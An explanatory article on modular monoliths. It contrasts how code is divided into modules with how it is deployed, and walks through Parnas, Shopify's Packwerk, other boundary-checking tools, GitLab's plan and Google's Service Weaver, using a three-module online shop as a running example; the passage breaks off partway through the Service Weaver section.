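# Modular monoliths: separating how software is divided from how it is deployed

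## Modules in the code and processes in operation

A modular monolith is a program that runs as one unit, although its developers have divided its code into modules and enforce the boundaries between them. The usual alternative for a large system is microservices, which are small programs that a company deploys and releases separately and that exchange messages over a network. The term goes back to a workshop of software architects in May 2011, according to Jamshidi, Pahl and colleagues (2018), in *Microservices*. A team choosing between a monolith and microservices has to decide both how to divide the code, meaning what each part may use from the others, and whether the parts run together or apart.

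### A shop in three modules

Take the program behind a small online shop. Its developers have split the code into three modules. A module is a named part of a program with an interface, which other parts may use, and internals, which they may not. (The e-commerce company Shopify and Google's Service Weaver framework say "component" for the same thing.)

- Orders keeps the list of orders. Its interface has two procedures: `place(customer, items)`, and `release(item)`, which sends out any orders that were waiting for an item.
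- Billing takes payment through `charge(customer, items)`. The tax rules and the choice of card company are internals.
- Stock counts the goods on the shelves. Other modules may call `available(item)` and, when a delivery comes in, `receive(item, quantity)`. The table that holds the counts is internal.

The rules about which module may use what are the shop's logical boundaries. They don't determine how the shop runs. A process is a running program together with the memory the operating system reserves for it, and deployment means putting a version of a program onto machines and starting it there. If the whole shop runs as one process, Orders charges a customer with an ordinary function call. The processor jumps to Billing's code, which works in the same memory, and jumps back with the result. If Billing runs in its own process, a physical boundary separates them, and the processor cannot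 simply jump from Orders' code to Billing's.

The common substitute is the remote procedure call (RPC). *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a working version built at Xerox. In the shop example, Orders makes a normal local call, but the call reaches a stub, a small stand-in with the same interface as Billing. The stub packs the name of the procedure and its arguments into packets, and a communications package sends them to the other machine, resending any that get lost. There a second stub unpacks them and makes a normal local call to the real Billing. Orders waits until the result comes back the same way. At Xerox, a tool generated the stubs from the interface, which was mainly a list of procedure names with the types of their arguments and results.

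Birrell and Nelson add that the two programs would still work if they were moved onto one machine and bound together without the stubs. So the same modules can run in one process or in several. But a remote call still differs from a local one. A simple local call on their machines took less than 10 microseconds, while even the fastest packet exchange on their faster network averaged 120. A memory address from one process is useless in another. And when the modules run in separate processes, Billing can crash while Orders keeps running, which is one of the difficulties that Birrell and Nelson expected RPC to leave in place.

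### What a module should hide

The classic advice on how to divide code into modules comes from Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He compared two designs for a program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. One design follows the flowchart, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, and a master control that runs them in turn. These modules share tables in memory, so the programmers of each module must know how the tables are laid out. In the other design, a separate module stores the lines, and the rest of the program accesses them only through function calls, such as one that returns the third character of the second word of a given line.

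Parnas then considered decisions that someone might later want to reverse. If the lines no longer all fit in memory, or packing four characters into each machine word turns out to be a bad idea, the flowchart design needs changes in every module, while the alternative needs them only in line storage. If the program is to store the rotations themselves instead of an index to them, the flowchart design needs changes in the rotation, sorting and printing modules, and the alternative only in the rotation module. Parnas concluded that designers should list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one to a module that hides it from the others. He called this information hiding.

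In the shop, Stock hides how it stores its counts. When the owners open a second warehouse, the developers rewrite the table inside Stock, and Billing still calls `available(item)`.

This is modest evidence. Parnas worked through one small program, which he thought a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he described his view that the second design was easier to understand as a "subjective judgment". His comparison of which parts of each design a change would affect is firmer, since a reader can check it against the two designs.

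The rule doesn't specify where modules run. Parnas pointed out that the two designs could yield identical programs once assembled and still differ substantially for the people who have to change them. He wanted tools that would copy one module's routines into another's code to avoid the overhead of extra calls, and he accepted that the separation might then no longer be visible in the final code. A boundary in his sense organises work and knowledge, and it need not coincide with a boundary between processes.

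### Four combinations

If the two decisions are separate, there are four ways to combine them. Brown's *Modular Monoliths* (2018) places them on a chart of modularity against the number of deployment units. Here is the shop in each position.

| | One process | Several processes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak logical boundaries | Unstructured monolith. Billing's code reads Stock's table directly. When Stock's developers change the table, Billing breaks. | Distributed monolith. Billing runs on its own machine but still reads Stock's table in a shared database. A change to the table means changing and releasing both services together. |
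| Enforced logical boundaries | Modular monolith. The compiler or another tool rejects code in Billing that touches the table. Billing calls `available(item)`, an ordinary function call. | Well-divided microservices. Stock has its own process and its own data. Billing sends it a request for `available(item)`, and Stock's team can change the table and release on its own. |

Enforcement here means that something other than good intentions stops developers from taking shortcuts. In Java, for example, code in other packages cannot use a class that isn't marked `public`, and the compiler rejects any program that tries. Brown warns that if developers make everything public, Java no longer distinguishes between designs that differ on paper.

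Teams do not usually set out to build a distributed monolith (Brown's "distributed big ball of mud"), which adds the overhead of network communication but gives them little independence. Jamshidi and colleagues note that badly drawn boundaries are especially harmful between microservices, where they can increase network traffic until performance and stability collapse. They also think that some projects do better as a monolith, and that such a monolith should still be modular, with modules less isolated than microservices.

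Not everybody uses the words this way. *Microservices* (Dragoni, Giallorenzo and colleagues, 2016) defines a monolith as an application "whose modules cannot be executed independently", and a microservice as a cohesive, independent process that interacts through messages. By that definition, both versions of the shop in the left-hand column are monoliths. *How modular can your monolith go?* (2024), an article on microservices.io, goes further and denies that there is such a thing as a modular monolith, because "monolith" describes a system as seen from outside, where each deployed part is a black box, while "modular" describes the inside of the box. That seems right, but it is an objection only to the label, and it depends on the same distinction between how code is divided and how it is deployed.

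### Why cycles matter

Whether modules can be separated depends on which modules need which others, as well as on which decisions each module hides. Parnas (1979) defined this relation strictly: A uses B if A may need a correctly working B to meet A's specification. Calling and using usually coincide, but not always. Code in Billing that reads Stock's table, for example, depends on Stock without calling it.

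A dependency graph is a map of these relations, with an arrow from each module to every module it uses. The shop's developers might end up with the following arrows. Orders uses Billing, because somebody has to take the payment. Billing uses Stock, because the shop charges only for goods that it can send today. Stock uses Orders, because a delivery should set waiting orders moving, so `receive` calls `release`. Each arrow is sensible taken alone. Together they form a cycle:

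Orders → Billing → Stock → Orders

A single delivery shows how this makes Stock harder to understand. `receive` in Stock calls `release` in Orders, which calls `charge` in Billing, which calls `available` in Stock. Billing therefore uses Stock's counts while `receive` is still running. If `receive` updates the table only after it has called Orders, the count is still zero when Billing checks it, and Billing charges nothing. A developer who reads only Stock's code cannot see that the order of those two steps matters.

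Testing also becomes harder, because a developer who wants to test Stock must load Orders, which needs Billing. *Granularity*, a 1996 column in The C++ Report, shows the same problem affecting both tests and releases in an application of eight packages (its word for groups of classes). In the original design, the engineers responsible for the dialog boxes package can test it with only the windows package. Then a new requirement makes the dialog boxes depend on the main application, which already depends on them. The same test now needs all seven other packages, including the database. Three of the packages must also always be released together, so they have in effect become one package.

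Parnas described the end state as a system where "nothing works until everything works", and his remedy was to forbid loops in which programs use each other. The programs then fall into levels. Those at level 0 use no others, those at level 1 use only those at level 0, and so on. A team can test and use each level, together with those below it, before the rest exists. *An idea you need to know*, a later tutorial from Essence of Software, ranks the paper's central idea among the most useful and least known in software.

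Running the three modules as separate services would not remove the cycle and could make things worse. If each remote call waits for an answer, Stock waits for Orders, Orders for Billing and Billing for Stock. If Stock can handle only one call at a time, the delivery never finishes.

What does remove the cycle is dependency inversion, which turns one arrow round. In the shop it takes three changes:

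1. Stock's interface gains a description of a listener, meaning anything with a procedure `arrived(item)`.
2. Orders provides such a procedure, which calls `release`, and registers it with Stock when the shop starts.
3. `receive` first updates the table and then calls `arrived` on every registered listener, whatever it may be.

Stock's code no longer refers to Orders. An arrow from Orders to Stock has replaced the one from Stock to Orders. Stock is now at level 0, Billing at level 1 and Orders at level 2. The developers can test Stock with a dummy listener or with none.

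At run time, however, a delivery still sets off the same chain of calls. The inversion is real only if Stock's specification changes along with its code. On Parnas's account, a program whose specification requires only that it make a certain call meets that specification once it makes the call correctly, even if the called program is faulty or missing. If Stock's specification still requires that waiting orders go out, Stock still uses Orders, and a tool that checks only which modules name each other in code will miss this. The specification should also say that listeners may call `available`, so that the update-first rule becomes a documented requirement instead of a hidden one.

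Parnas preferred to split a module where two programs would each benefit from using the other. The shop could divide Stock into Counts, which Billing uses, and Deliveries, which uses Orders. The arrows then run in a line from Deliveries through Orders and Billing to Counts. According to the column in The C++ Report, some such repair is always possible, but the need for repairs never ends. New requirements keep adding arrows, so somebody has to keep checking the graph for cycles.

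### Where the positions part

The three main positions on how to make the two decisions are to enforce the boundaries inside one program, to let a runtime (the software that starts and manages the program) choose the deployment split, and to run the parts as separate services. Supporters of all three can agree on everything so far, but they disagree about three questions.

Brown treats access modifiers (keywords such as `public`) and network boundaries as two ways to make a boundary between modules impermeable. He trusts discipline and code review less, since responsible professionals are "still human". A compiler's check adds no overhead at run time, but a developer in a hurry can often undo it by typing one word. A network boundary is harder to bypass because the two sides share no memory, but developers can still bypass it through a shared database, as in the distributed monolith.

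A team can decide how to split modules across processes while designing them, or write the modules first and place them later. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) argues against the second approach, in which developers write the application without regard to location, then move the parts that communicate most into the same process, and finally test what happens when machines and networks fail. The paper puts the gap in speed between local and remote calls at four to five orders of magnitude, but considers it the least fundamental problem. It treats partial failure, where one part stops and the rest keeps running without information about what was completed, as more serious. It argues that a design that ignores partial failure at the start can't be fixed by tuning it later.

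The remaining question is which parts must be able to fail or be released independently. *The trade-offs between Monolithic vs. Distributed Architectures* (Felisberto, 2024) points out that when all the parts are deployed together, a fault in one can bring down the whole system. Dragoni and colleagues object that changing any module of a monolith means restarting all of it. Separate services can avoid both problems, but only if the code allows for it. Suppose Billing crashes. If Orders runs in its own process, it survives, but `place` still needs a payment, so the shop can keep selling only if the code can accept an order now and charge for it later.

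## The case for enforcing module boundaries inside one program

Developers who ask for microservices often want to change one part of a system without understanding the rest, and to keep other teams' code out of that part's internals. Neither goal requires a network. Supporters of the modular monolith argue that a company can achieve both inside one program, as long as a tool checks the boundaries whenever the code changes.

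The best-documented example is Shopify, whose software runs online shops for merchants. In a 2019 talk reported in InfoQ's *How Shopify Migrated to a Modular Monolith*, Kirsten Westeinde, a senior engineer at the company, said that everything Shopify liked about its monolith came from keeping the code in one place and deploying it together, while its problems were "a direct result of a lack of boundaries" in the code. If she was right, Shopify needed to add boundaries but didn't need to change how it deployed the code.

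A network supplies only part of a good boundary. If Billing and Stock run as separate services, Billing can't reach into Stock's memory, but the interface between them is no better than before. Shopify made this point in 2020 when it announced Packwerk, its boundary checker, and called a move to several machines "a topology change, not an architectural change". If a badly designed interface forces Billing to make six calls to Stock for every order, it still makes six calls after the split, and each of them can now be slow or fail because of the network. A network also doesn't remove dependency cycles, whereas a tool that reads the code can reject them before release.

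Mistakes are also easier to fix inside one program. Nobody knows at the start where the boundaries should go, and Shopify advises teams to redesign as late as possible, because the teams keep learning about their business. Suppose the shop's developers decide that Orders should check stock before it requests a payment from Billing. In one program, they change both modules, run the tests and release the result. With two services, the old version of one may run alongside the new version of the other for a while, and the developers have to make that combination work too. *Modular Monolith* (Su and Li, 2024), a review of what practitioners have published on the subject, reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, chose a modular monolith for its time-tracking feature partly because its developers expected a misplaced service boundary to be much harder to fix.

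Enforcing module boundaries inside one program doesn't give a module its own release schedule or keep it running when the process crashes. Supporters accept these limits for most modules and deploy a few separately, as Shopify did for storefront rendering and the storage of card numbers.

### How Shopify divided its code

Shopify's main program is written in Ruby with the web framework Ruby on Rails, and dates from 2006 or earlier. For years it had no internal boundaries, and by 2016 this was slowing the company down. The code for shipping rates could call the code for tax rates, so a change to taxes might alter shipping rates for no obvious reason. Small changes also broke tests in unrelated places. A new developer on the shipping team had to learn how the program created orders and processed payments.

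Shopify surveyed the program's developers about their main difficulties and set up a small team in early 2017. It considered microservices but decided against them. Each service would have needed its own test and deployment pipeline, every call between services would have added delay and a chance of failure, and a large redesign would have meant coordinating several releases.

The team began by reorganizing the files. A typical Rails application groups code by technical role, with one folder for classes that represent data, another for classes that handle web requests, and so on. The team listed about 6,000 classes in a spreadsheet and assigned each by hand to a component such as orders, shipping or billing. Scripts then moved all the files in a single pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code). Moving everything at once disrupted the other developers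 only once, but GitHub registered many of the moves as deletions and no longer connected those files to their history.

Next, each component was supposed to get a public interface and sole ownership of its data. The central team supplied patterns and tools, but it needed people who knew each part of the business to help do the work. Shopify reports one clear success from this period. It replaced its tax engine with a completely new one, which it thinks would have been almost impossible before. That is the company's own judgment, and there is no comparison to test it against, but a tax engine is the sort of thing Parnas wanted a module to hide.

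Interfaces alone were not enough. In a 2020 progress report, when the program had over 2.8 million lines of Ruby and 37 components, Shopify described its first look at the dependency graph. Every component depended on over half of the others, and there were many cycles. With 37 components, that means at least 19 dependencies for each one, or about 700 in total. In large parts of the code, the new interfaces had only added a layer of indirection to the existing tangled dependencies, so developers had more pieces to change.

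The worst case was `Shop`, the class that represents a merchant's shop. Almost everything depended on it, so to avoid cycles it could depend on almost nothing. The developers' strategy was to move concrete behaviour out of such classes until `Shop` held little more than the shop's identity. They also reversed dependencies using publish/subscribe, in which one component announces an event and others register to hear of it, as Orders does with Stock's listener. Where the right direction wasn't clear, they sorted components into layers and dealt first with dependencies between layers.

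Some boundaries were also in the wrong place. The team at first concentrated on separating components from each other, but code that belonged together was still spread over several of them, and small changes to the program's behavior still touched many components. Much of the old code was grouped by the data it used, because Rails developers tend to start a design from the database tables. Shopify came to prefer grouping code by the task it performs. It also began work on a tool that counts how many components each pull request touches, a number that should fall over time if the boundaries are good. This count is useful because a dependency checker enforces badly placed boundaries as well as good ones. Shopify admits that its early decoupling sometimes "reinforced a broken state".

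### From logging calls to reading names

Shopify's first checking tool, Wedge, worked by watching the program run:

1. As the test suite ran, Ruby's tracepoints (hooks that run extra code whenever the program calls a method) logged every call.
2. A script sorted callers and callees by component and kept only the calls that crossed from one component to another.
3. Wedge combined these with information from the code itself, such as associations, which are Rails declarations that link one database-backed class to another. It treated every association between components as a violation, and every call except those to methods that were explicitly public.
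4. It gave each component a score and a list of violations.

This took over an hour, too long for a developer waiting to merge a change. The log was also enormous and sometimes ambiguous. For example, if a class in Billing inherits a method from a class in Orders, and that method calls Stock, it isn't clear whether the call comes from Billing or Orders. A log of test runs also contains only the calls that the tests trigger.

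Shopify had planned to go further and have each component load only the components it had declared, so that any other use would cause an error while the program ran. Before it wrote Packwerk, the company tried several ideas that required less work. Ruby's `private_constant` keyword can hide a class, but if a developer applies it after the class has been defined, Ruby doesn't check the first use, and the keyword doesn't control dependencies at all. Packaging each component as a gem (Ruby's format for shared libraries) gives it a list of dependencies, but the main program can then use the gem's own dependencies without declaring them. A test that rejected new associations between components didn't account for the direction of the dependency. An experimental library called Modulation would have replaced Rails' way of loading code, and backing out would have meant reverting changes in hundreds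 of files.

Packwerk reads the code without running it. In Ruby, the name of a class is a constant, and a developer usually has to write a class's name to use it from another component. In the line `Shop.first`, Packwerk looks only at the reference to the constant `Shop`, not at the call to the method `first`.

1. It collects the constants that appear in each file.
2. It works out which file defines each constant, using the naming convention that Rails itself uses to load code. The class `Some::Nested::Model` must be in a file whose path ends in `some/nested/model.rb`.
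3. From the path it determines which package the constant belongs to. A package is Packwerk's word for a module, and consists of a folder with a configuration file called `package.yml`.
4. It accepts the reference if the using package has declared a dependency on the other package and the constant is public there.
5. It looks up any other reference in a list of old violations and reports those that aren't on it.

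Packwerk took a few minutes to check all of Shopify's largest codebase, so the company could run it on every pull request and stop new violations before they reached the main code.

### A violation in the shop

Suppose the online shop is a Rails application, and its developers have already removed the cycle by giving Stock a listener. Billing's `package.yml` then reads:

```yaml
enforce_dependencies: true
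enforce_privacy: true
dependencies:
  - packages/stock
```

Stock's file has the same two `enforce` lines and lists no dependencies. Its public folder contains one class, `Stock::Api`, with the procedures `available` and `receive`. The class `Stock::Count`, which reads and writes the table of counts, is private because it is in another folder.

A developer working on Billing wants the exact number on the shelf, and writes this in `payment.rb`:

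```ruby
count = Stock::Count.find_by(item: item)
```

Ruby runs this without an error. Packwerk traces the constant `Stock::Count` to the Stock package. Billing has declared a dependency on Stock, so the dependency check passes. But the class isn't public, so Packwerk reports a privacy violation with the file and advice on what to do next. The developer can call `Stock::Api.available(item)` instead, or ask Stock's team to extend the interface.

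If the line was already there when the shop adopted Packwerk, the developers can record it in a todo file, `package_todo.yml`, in Billing's folder:

```yaml
packages/stock:
  "::Stock::Count":
    violations:
      - privacy
    files:
      - packages/billing/app/models/billing/payment.rb
```

The check now passes, and fails again if the same shortcut appears in another file. This lets a company with thousands of old violations start enforcing boundaries immediately. *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024), on Rails at Scale, the blog of Shopify's Ruby developers, compares this approach to declaring bankruptcy. The record is fairly coarse, though. Packwerk matches an entry by constant, file and type of violation, according to the source code on RubyDoc.info's *Class* page for the todo file. A developer can therefore add ten more uses of `Stock::Count` to `payment.rb` without setting off the check.

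The todo file also lists what a team must fix before a module can be independent. Shopify's Shipping team used theirs as a guide when they moved part of the main program into a separate service. But Shopify also allowed some new violations. If nobody had yet worked out a pattern for making a dependency point the right way, the company advised teams to record the violation and fix it later.

Suppose a developer undoes the shop's earlier repair and writes `Orders::Api.release(item)` inside Stock's `receive`. Packwerk reports a dependency violation, since Stock has declared no dependencies. The developer might silence it by adding `packages/orders` to Stock's configuration, which is about as easy as typing `public` in Java. But a second command, `packwerk validate`, checks that the declared dependencies form no cycle, and it fails on Orders → Billing → Stock → Orders. Without a cycle, the new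 line would pass, but reviewers could still see it because it would be in a short configuration file instead of deep in the code.

Shopify's tool Packwerk looks for references to constants, so it misses shortcuts that don't name one. For example, Orders might pass a `Stock::Count` object to Billing, which then calls `item_count.quantity`. According to its GitHub page, Packwerk ignores method calls and passed objects, as well as code that Rails' standard loader doesn't load. Its developers chose to miss some violations rather than report harmless references as violations. In the 2020 announcement, Shopify argued that getting most of the references right would be enough to improve the code.

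Shopify has since moved the privacy check out of Packwerk into an add-on, without which the shop's `enforce_privacy` line has no effect. RubyDoc.info's *packwerk-extensions* lists the privacy check alongside checks that limit a package's use to named packages or to its neighbours in the folder tree, and one that lets packages depend only on the layers below them. Packwerk is still being developed, and RubyGems' *packwerk 3.3.0* (2026) dates that release to 6 May 2026. The page lists almost 20 million downloads over all versions, but this is a poor guide to how many teams use the tool, because a test server may download a gem afresh on every run. Docs.rs' *pks 0.2.40* describes a reimplementation in the language Rust, with experimental support for Ruby programs that don't use Rails.

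### How far Shopify had got by 2020

When Shopify wrote its progress report, about a third of its 37 components used Packwerk, though nobody had ordered teams to adopt it. Around the same time, the main program had 48 packages, with 30 boundary enforcements among them, according to the Packwerk announcement. Shopify said that "almost no component has a complete, strong boundary yet".

This was partly because of how the company had started. It had drawn boundaries through the whole program at once, planning to strengthen them later, so every file quickly had a team responsible for it. The program could send each error report to the right team, and teams could share the work of upgrading Rails. But large amounts of old code sat on both sides of every boundary. In some other applications, Shopify instead split off small, clean components and let them grow. These components had strong boundaries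 from the start, but the large remainder of the code had no structure. Big redesigns tend to stay unfinished for a long time, so Shopify recommended choosing the approach whose unfinished state would be more useful.

Shopify also concluded that the tool was the easy part of enforcing boundaries. It used a model from the psychologist B. J. Fogg, in which people do something only when they have the ability, the motivation and a prompt. Packwerk's error message is a prompt, but it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know how to reverse a dependency. An earlier attempt to make all components use the same style of interface had failed for a similar reason. It added rules without making any difficult problem easier, and some developers bent their problems to fit the rules. The company turned to training, pairing and a discussion group of about 400 members.

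A tool can enforce boundaries without a network, but Packwerk's enforcement was limited. It could stop new violations in packages where developers had enabled it, but it couldn't remove old ones, and by 2020 developers hadn't enabled it for most of Shopify's components. The company's later retrospective said only that a well-defined dependency graph would lead to more modular code "in theory".

### What other tools can detect

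Shopify criticized Ruby for loading every dependency into one global set of names, and Packwerk has to work around this. Other languages provide more support for tools that enforce module boundaries.

Java's module system, introduced in 2017 with Java 9, adds a level above access modifiers. Each module has a file that lists the modules it requires and the packages it exports. Other modules can't use the classes in an unexported package, even `public` ones. Java enforces this both when compiling and when running the program, so code can't get round it by looking up a class by name. The compiler also rejects modules that require each other in a cycle. Whoever starts the program can still open a package with a command-line option.

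ArchUnit, an open-source library for Java, lets developers write such rules as ordinary tests. For example, a test can require that no class outside Stock uses a class in the package `stock.internal`. ArchUnit reads the compiled program and fails the test if it finds a violation. It can also check rules that the compiler can't express, such as an order of layers, and like Packwerk, it can set old violations aside. Spring Modulith provides ready-made rules for applications built with the Spring Boot framework. According to Su and Li, it treats each folder directly under the application's main folder as a module, and anything nested deeper as internal.

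Spring Modulith can also start selected modules, so developers can test a module in isolation, with only its declared dependencies loaded. If Billing has an undeclared dependency on Orders, it fails to start or fails its tests, even if its code never names Orders. Separate test suites of this kind were still a long-term aim at Shopify in 2020.

Build tools, which decide what gets compiled together, can enforce a boundary even earlier. In Google's Bazel, each part of a program can list the parts that may depend on it, and the build fails if any other part does. Richardson (2024), in *Architectural patterns for modular monoliths that enable fast flow*, recommends putting a module's interface in its own build module. Billing would then compile against only Stock's interface, without access to the class `Count`. Richardson recommends this to speed up builds, since the build tool no longer has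 to recompile Billing when Stock's internals change, but it also hides those internals from Billing.

Sorbet, a type checker for Ruby that the payments company Stripe released in 2019, checks the types of values that cross a boundary. A signature can state that `available` takes an item and returns a whole number, and Sorbet reports code that passes or expects anything else. It replaced Shopify's own library for this, which was slow on complex contracts and hard to keep up to date. Sorbet doesn't restrict which code may call `available`, but it helps Packwerk detect dependencies because signatures name types as constants. If a method in Billing has a signature that accepts a `Stock::Count`, Packwerk can detect a dependency that it would otherwise miss.

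None of these tools covers the database, where a query is just text. The remedy is to give each module its own schema (a named group of tables) and a database account with rights to that schema only. The database then rejects any query from Billing to Stock's table. If all modules log in with the same account, separate schemas are only a naming convention. The drawback is that a single query can no longer combine orders with stock levels, so some code has to fetch both through the interfaces and match them up. Shopify named efficient queries across components as one of two big obstacles to wider use of Packwerk. The company's search index and public query interface both relied heavily on Rails features that bypass component interfaces.

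The newest mechanism is Ruby Box, an experimental feature built into Ruby 4.0, which was released in December 2025. It loads code into separate spaces within one process, so a class or global variable defined in one box doesn't change those in another. This addresses Shopify's complaint about Ruby's global set of names. But objects can still pass between boxes, and Ruby Box has no list of which module may use which.

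The table applies four of the mechanisms to the shop, assuming that the developers have set up each one fully.

| Shortcut | Java modules | ArchUnit | Packwerk with its privacy add-on | Separate database accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing names Stock's internal class `Count` | Compiler rejects it | Test fails | Check fails | Not detected |
| Stock calls Orders' public interface without declaring it | Compiler rejects it | Test fails | Check fails | Not detected |
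| Billing calls a method on a `Count` object that Orders passed to it | Compiler rejects it | Test fails | Not detected | Not detected |
| Billing builds the name of an internal class as text and looks it up | Fails at run time | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Billing sends its own query to Stock's table | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Database refuses |

A Java team can close most routes around module boundaries by combining the module system with database accounts, while a Ruby team has to rely more on developers not looking for gaps. Even with every check in place, the modules share one process, so a determined developer could make Billing use Stock's database connection. These tools protect against haste and ignorance, which supporters of the modular monolith consider enough because the developers on both sides of a boundary work for the same company.

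### GitLab's plan

GitLab, which makes a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, also has a Rails monolith as its main program. It contains over 2.2 million lines of Ruby, and hundreds of engineers work on it. In *GitLab Modular Monolith*, grzesiek and fabiopitino (May 2023) proposed dividing it into modules. They complained that new engineers took a long time to become productive, that changes that seemed isolated had distant effects, and that Ruby offered no effective way to enforce boundaries. Like Shopify, they considered the main difficulty organisational.

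Shopify mostly wanted a large program to feel small to the people working on it. GitLab also wants to deploy and run parts of its program separately, which its tangled code made impossible. Many of its customers install the software on their own machines, so any design has to work for them as well as for GitLab's own website.

The plan begins with trial projects and a list of bounded contexts, which are areas of the business, such as merge requests, that have their own vocabulary. Each context becomes a top-level Packwerk package whose classes share a prefix, and a large package may contain smaller ones with their own internals. A working group finished defining the contexts in April 2024, and GitLab has assigned people to look after each module. But in June 2026 the plan still had the status "proposed", and four of its eight steps were marked as to do: training, tools for reversing dependencies,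 the move to one-way dependencies, and a way to run parts separately.

GitLab's *Package boundaries* sets separate rules for code that runs in users' browsers. Shared code may not import anything from a particular feature, for example, and existing violations go into one baseline file per rule so that only new ones fail. The guide also warns against merging two pieces of text from different packages just because they are identical. If they stand for different concepts, a shared constant would tie together packages that had no reason to depend on each other.

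GitLab's case supports Shopify's account of the problem, since GitLab had a similar program and described the same symptoms. It offers much less evidence about the remedy, because three years after the proposal GitLab had yet to take the steps that would test the boundaries hardest.

### How practitioners use the term

Companies that say they have a modular monolith may mean different things by it. Su and Li searched Google for pages that mentioned microservices together with modular monoliths or Service Weaver, Google's framework for writing one program and deploying it as several. They examined 140 results and kept 64. The earliest dated from 2019, and the number rose sharply in 2023. Google released Service Weaver that year, so some of the rise may reflect interest in the framework more than in the architecture.

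The definition Su and Li distilled is close to the one used here, with loosely coupled modules, explicit dependencies and a single unit of deployment. The detailed characteristics are less consistent. In some of the pages, developers deploy modules independently and choose a different database for each, while in others the whole system has one database schema and no strict ownership of data. Su and Li's list describes the application as a single process, yet it also allows each module its own virtual machine. The disagreements are mostly about where modules run and who controls their data, which a team would most need to settle before calling its system modular.

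Su and Li found four companies that had chosen a modular monolith over microservices: Shopify, Gusto, Appsmith and the casino team at PlayTech. Appsmith's customers install its product on their own servers, so it wanted to give them a single program to run. PlayTech's team had seen other departments constantly reworking their microservices and thought this would be an unnecessary burden for a single team. None of the four used any of the three frameworks in the review (Service Weaver, Spring Modulith and Light-hybrid-4j). Light-hybrid-4j loads separately compiled services from a shared folder into one Java process, and lets a team move a busy service out later.

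A search of peer-reviewed work found little more agreement. Al-Qora'n and Al-Said Ahmad (2025), in *Modular Monolith Architecture in Cloud Environments*, narrowed 369 records to 15 studies and found inconsistent terms, no generally accepted definition and few measurements. They also criticise Su and Li for relying on online sources. The criticism is fair where Su and Li report benefits, because a company's blog is a poor place to look for evidence against the company's own design. But blogs are the right material for finding out how practitioners use a term. A bigger weakness in Su and Li's evidence on usage is that their search required the word "microservices", so it was bound to favour pages that define one architecture by contrast with the other. *How modular can your monolith go?* suggests replacing "modular monolith" with "domain-oriented component architecture", a name that at least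 puts the division of the code first.

### Whether one program can carry the load

Shopify is strong evidence that a single program can serve a very large business, despite the common worry that it can't. According to the Rails Foundation's *Shopify*, a profile of the company, its monolith powered $14.6 billion of merchants' sales during Black Friday 2025. Traffic peaked at 489 million requests per minute at the edge of Shopify's network and more than 53 million database queries per second. Over 3,100 engineers worked at the company.

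These numbers come from an organisation that promotes Rails and has Shopify as a founding member. The request count also includes some requests that the monolith never handled, because servers at the network's edge can answer many themselves and the separate storefront service takes others. Still, the sales passed through a program that Shopify deploys as one unit. Shopify handles the load by running many copies of the program and dividing merchants' data among groups of servers.

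None of that depends on clean module boundaries. Shopify can run extra copies of a tangled program as easily as copies of a tidy one, and it ran copies of a tangled one until 2017.

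## The case for letting a runtime decide where each module runs

Shopify kept most of its main program in one process but moved storefront rendering and card number storage into separate services. A team that expects to do something similar has to guess early which modules will need to run separately, because separating one later means adding network code to it and to everything that calls it. If a runtime decided where each module runs, the team could postpone that decision.

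Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues (2023) make this case in detail in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*. They argue that microservices "conflate" logical boundaries with physical ones. When the shop's developers turn Billing into a service, they get a clear interface, but they also get a separate process, network code to maintain and a separate release schedule, even if they only wanted the interface.

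The paper comes from Google, where an internal survey asked infrastructure teams why developers split programs. They wanted to scale parts independently, contain crashes, keep code from becoming entangled and release parts at different rates. Of these, only the wish to avoid entangled code concerns logical boundaries. Against the benefits, the paper sets five complaints:

1. Splitting hurts performance, because the program has to pack data into messages and send them over a network.
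2. It hurts correctness, because nobody can reason about every combination of versions that may be running together.
3. It makes the system hard to manage. Developers have many programs to build, test and deploy, and running all of them on one laptop for a test is a project in itself.
4. It freezes interfaces. Once other services rely on an interface, changing it breaks them, so old interfaces linger and new ones pile up on top.
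5. It slows development, because a change that affects several services can't go out in one step.

The performance complaint is about where the parts run, while the complaints about correctness, frozen interfaces and slow development are mostly about releasing them separately. Ghemawat and colleagues therefore blame two habits: developers decide by hand how to split an application into programs, then write network code that makes the split hard to change, and companies release each program on its own schedule.

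They propose three rules instead. Developers should write a single program divided into modules. A runtime should assign the modules to processes, based on how the program behaves when it runs. And the company should release the whole program atomically, so that different versions never interact. A modular monolith already follows the first rule and nearly follows the third, because each request runs inside one copy of the program. The main difference is that the proposed runtime can spread the modules over several processes.

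### From a Go interface to a running process

Service Weaver, which Google released in March 2023, puts the proposal into practice for programs in Go, a language that Google developed. A module is a Go interface (a list of procedures with their types) together with a type that implements it. In the style of the first release, the shop's Billing module would look like this:

```go
type Billing interface {
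    Charge(ctx context.Context, customer string, items []string) error
}

type billing struct {
    weaver.Implements[Billing]
}

func (billing) Charge(ctx context.Context, customer string, items []string) error {
    // work out the tax and take the payment
    return nil
}
```

Orders asks for Billing by its interface and then calls it. Here `o` stands for Orders itself:

```go
billing, err := weaver.Get[Billing](o)
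err = billing.Charge(ctx, customer, items)
```

Neither piece of code specifies where Billing runs. The rest of the machinery works as follows:

1. Before compilation, a code generator looks for the `weaver.Implements` lines and lists all the modules. For each one it writes stubs like those in Birrell and Nelson's system.
2. The compiler builds all the modules and the generated code into one executable file. Any process that runs this file can host any of the modules.
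3. The file also contains a proclet, a small manager that starts the modules in its own process, stops them and restarts them after a failure. (In the code that Google released, it goes by the name "weavelet", according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev.)
4. Each proclet has a parent process, the envelope, and communicates with it through a pipe, a channel between processes on one machine. The proclet reports that it is ready, and asks at intervals which modules it should host.
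5. The envelopes relay these messages to a global manager. It starts processes on the available machines, collects data on their health and load, adds or removes copies of modules, and decides which modules to place together.

Developers can run the whole program as one process on a laptop with one command and deploy it to Google's cloud with another. Google's *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023) promises that the program will behave the same in both cases without being changed or recompiled.

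Suppose a customer places an order while Orders and Billing share a process. `Get` returns a client for the Billing module in that process, and `Charge` is an ordinary method call.

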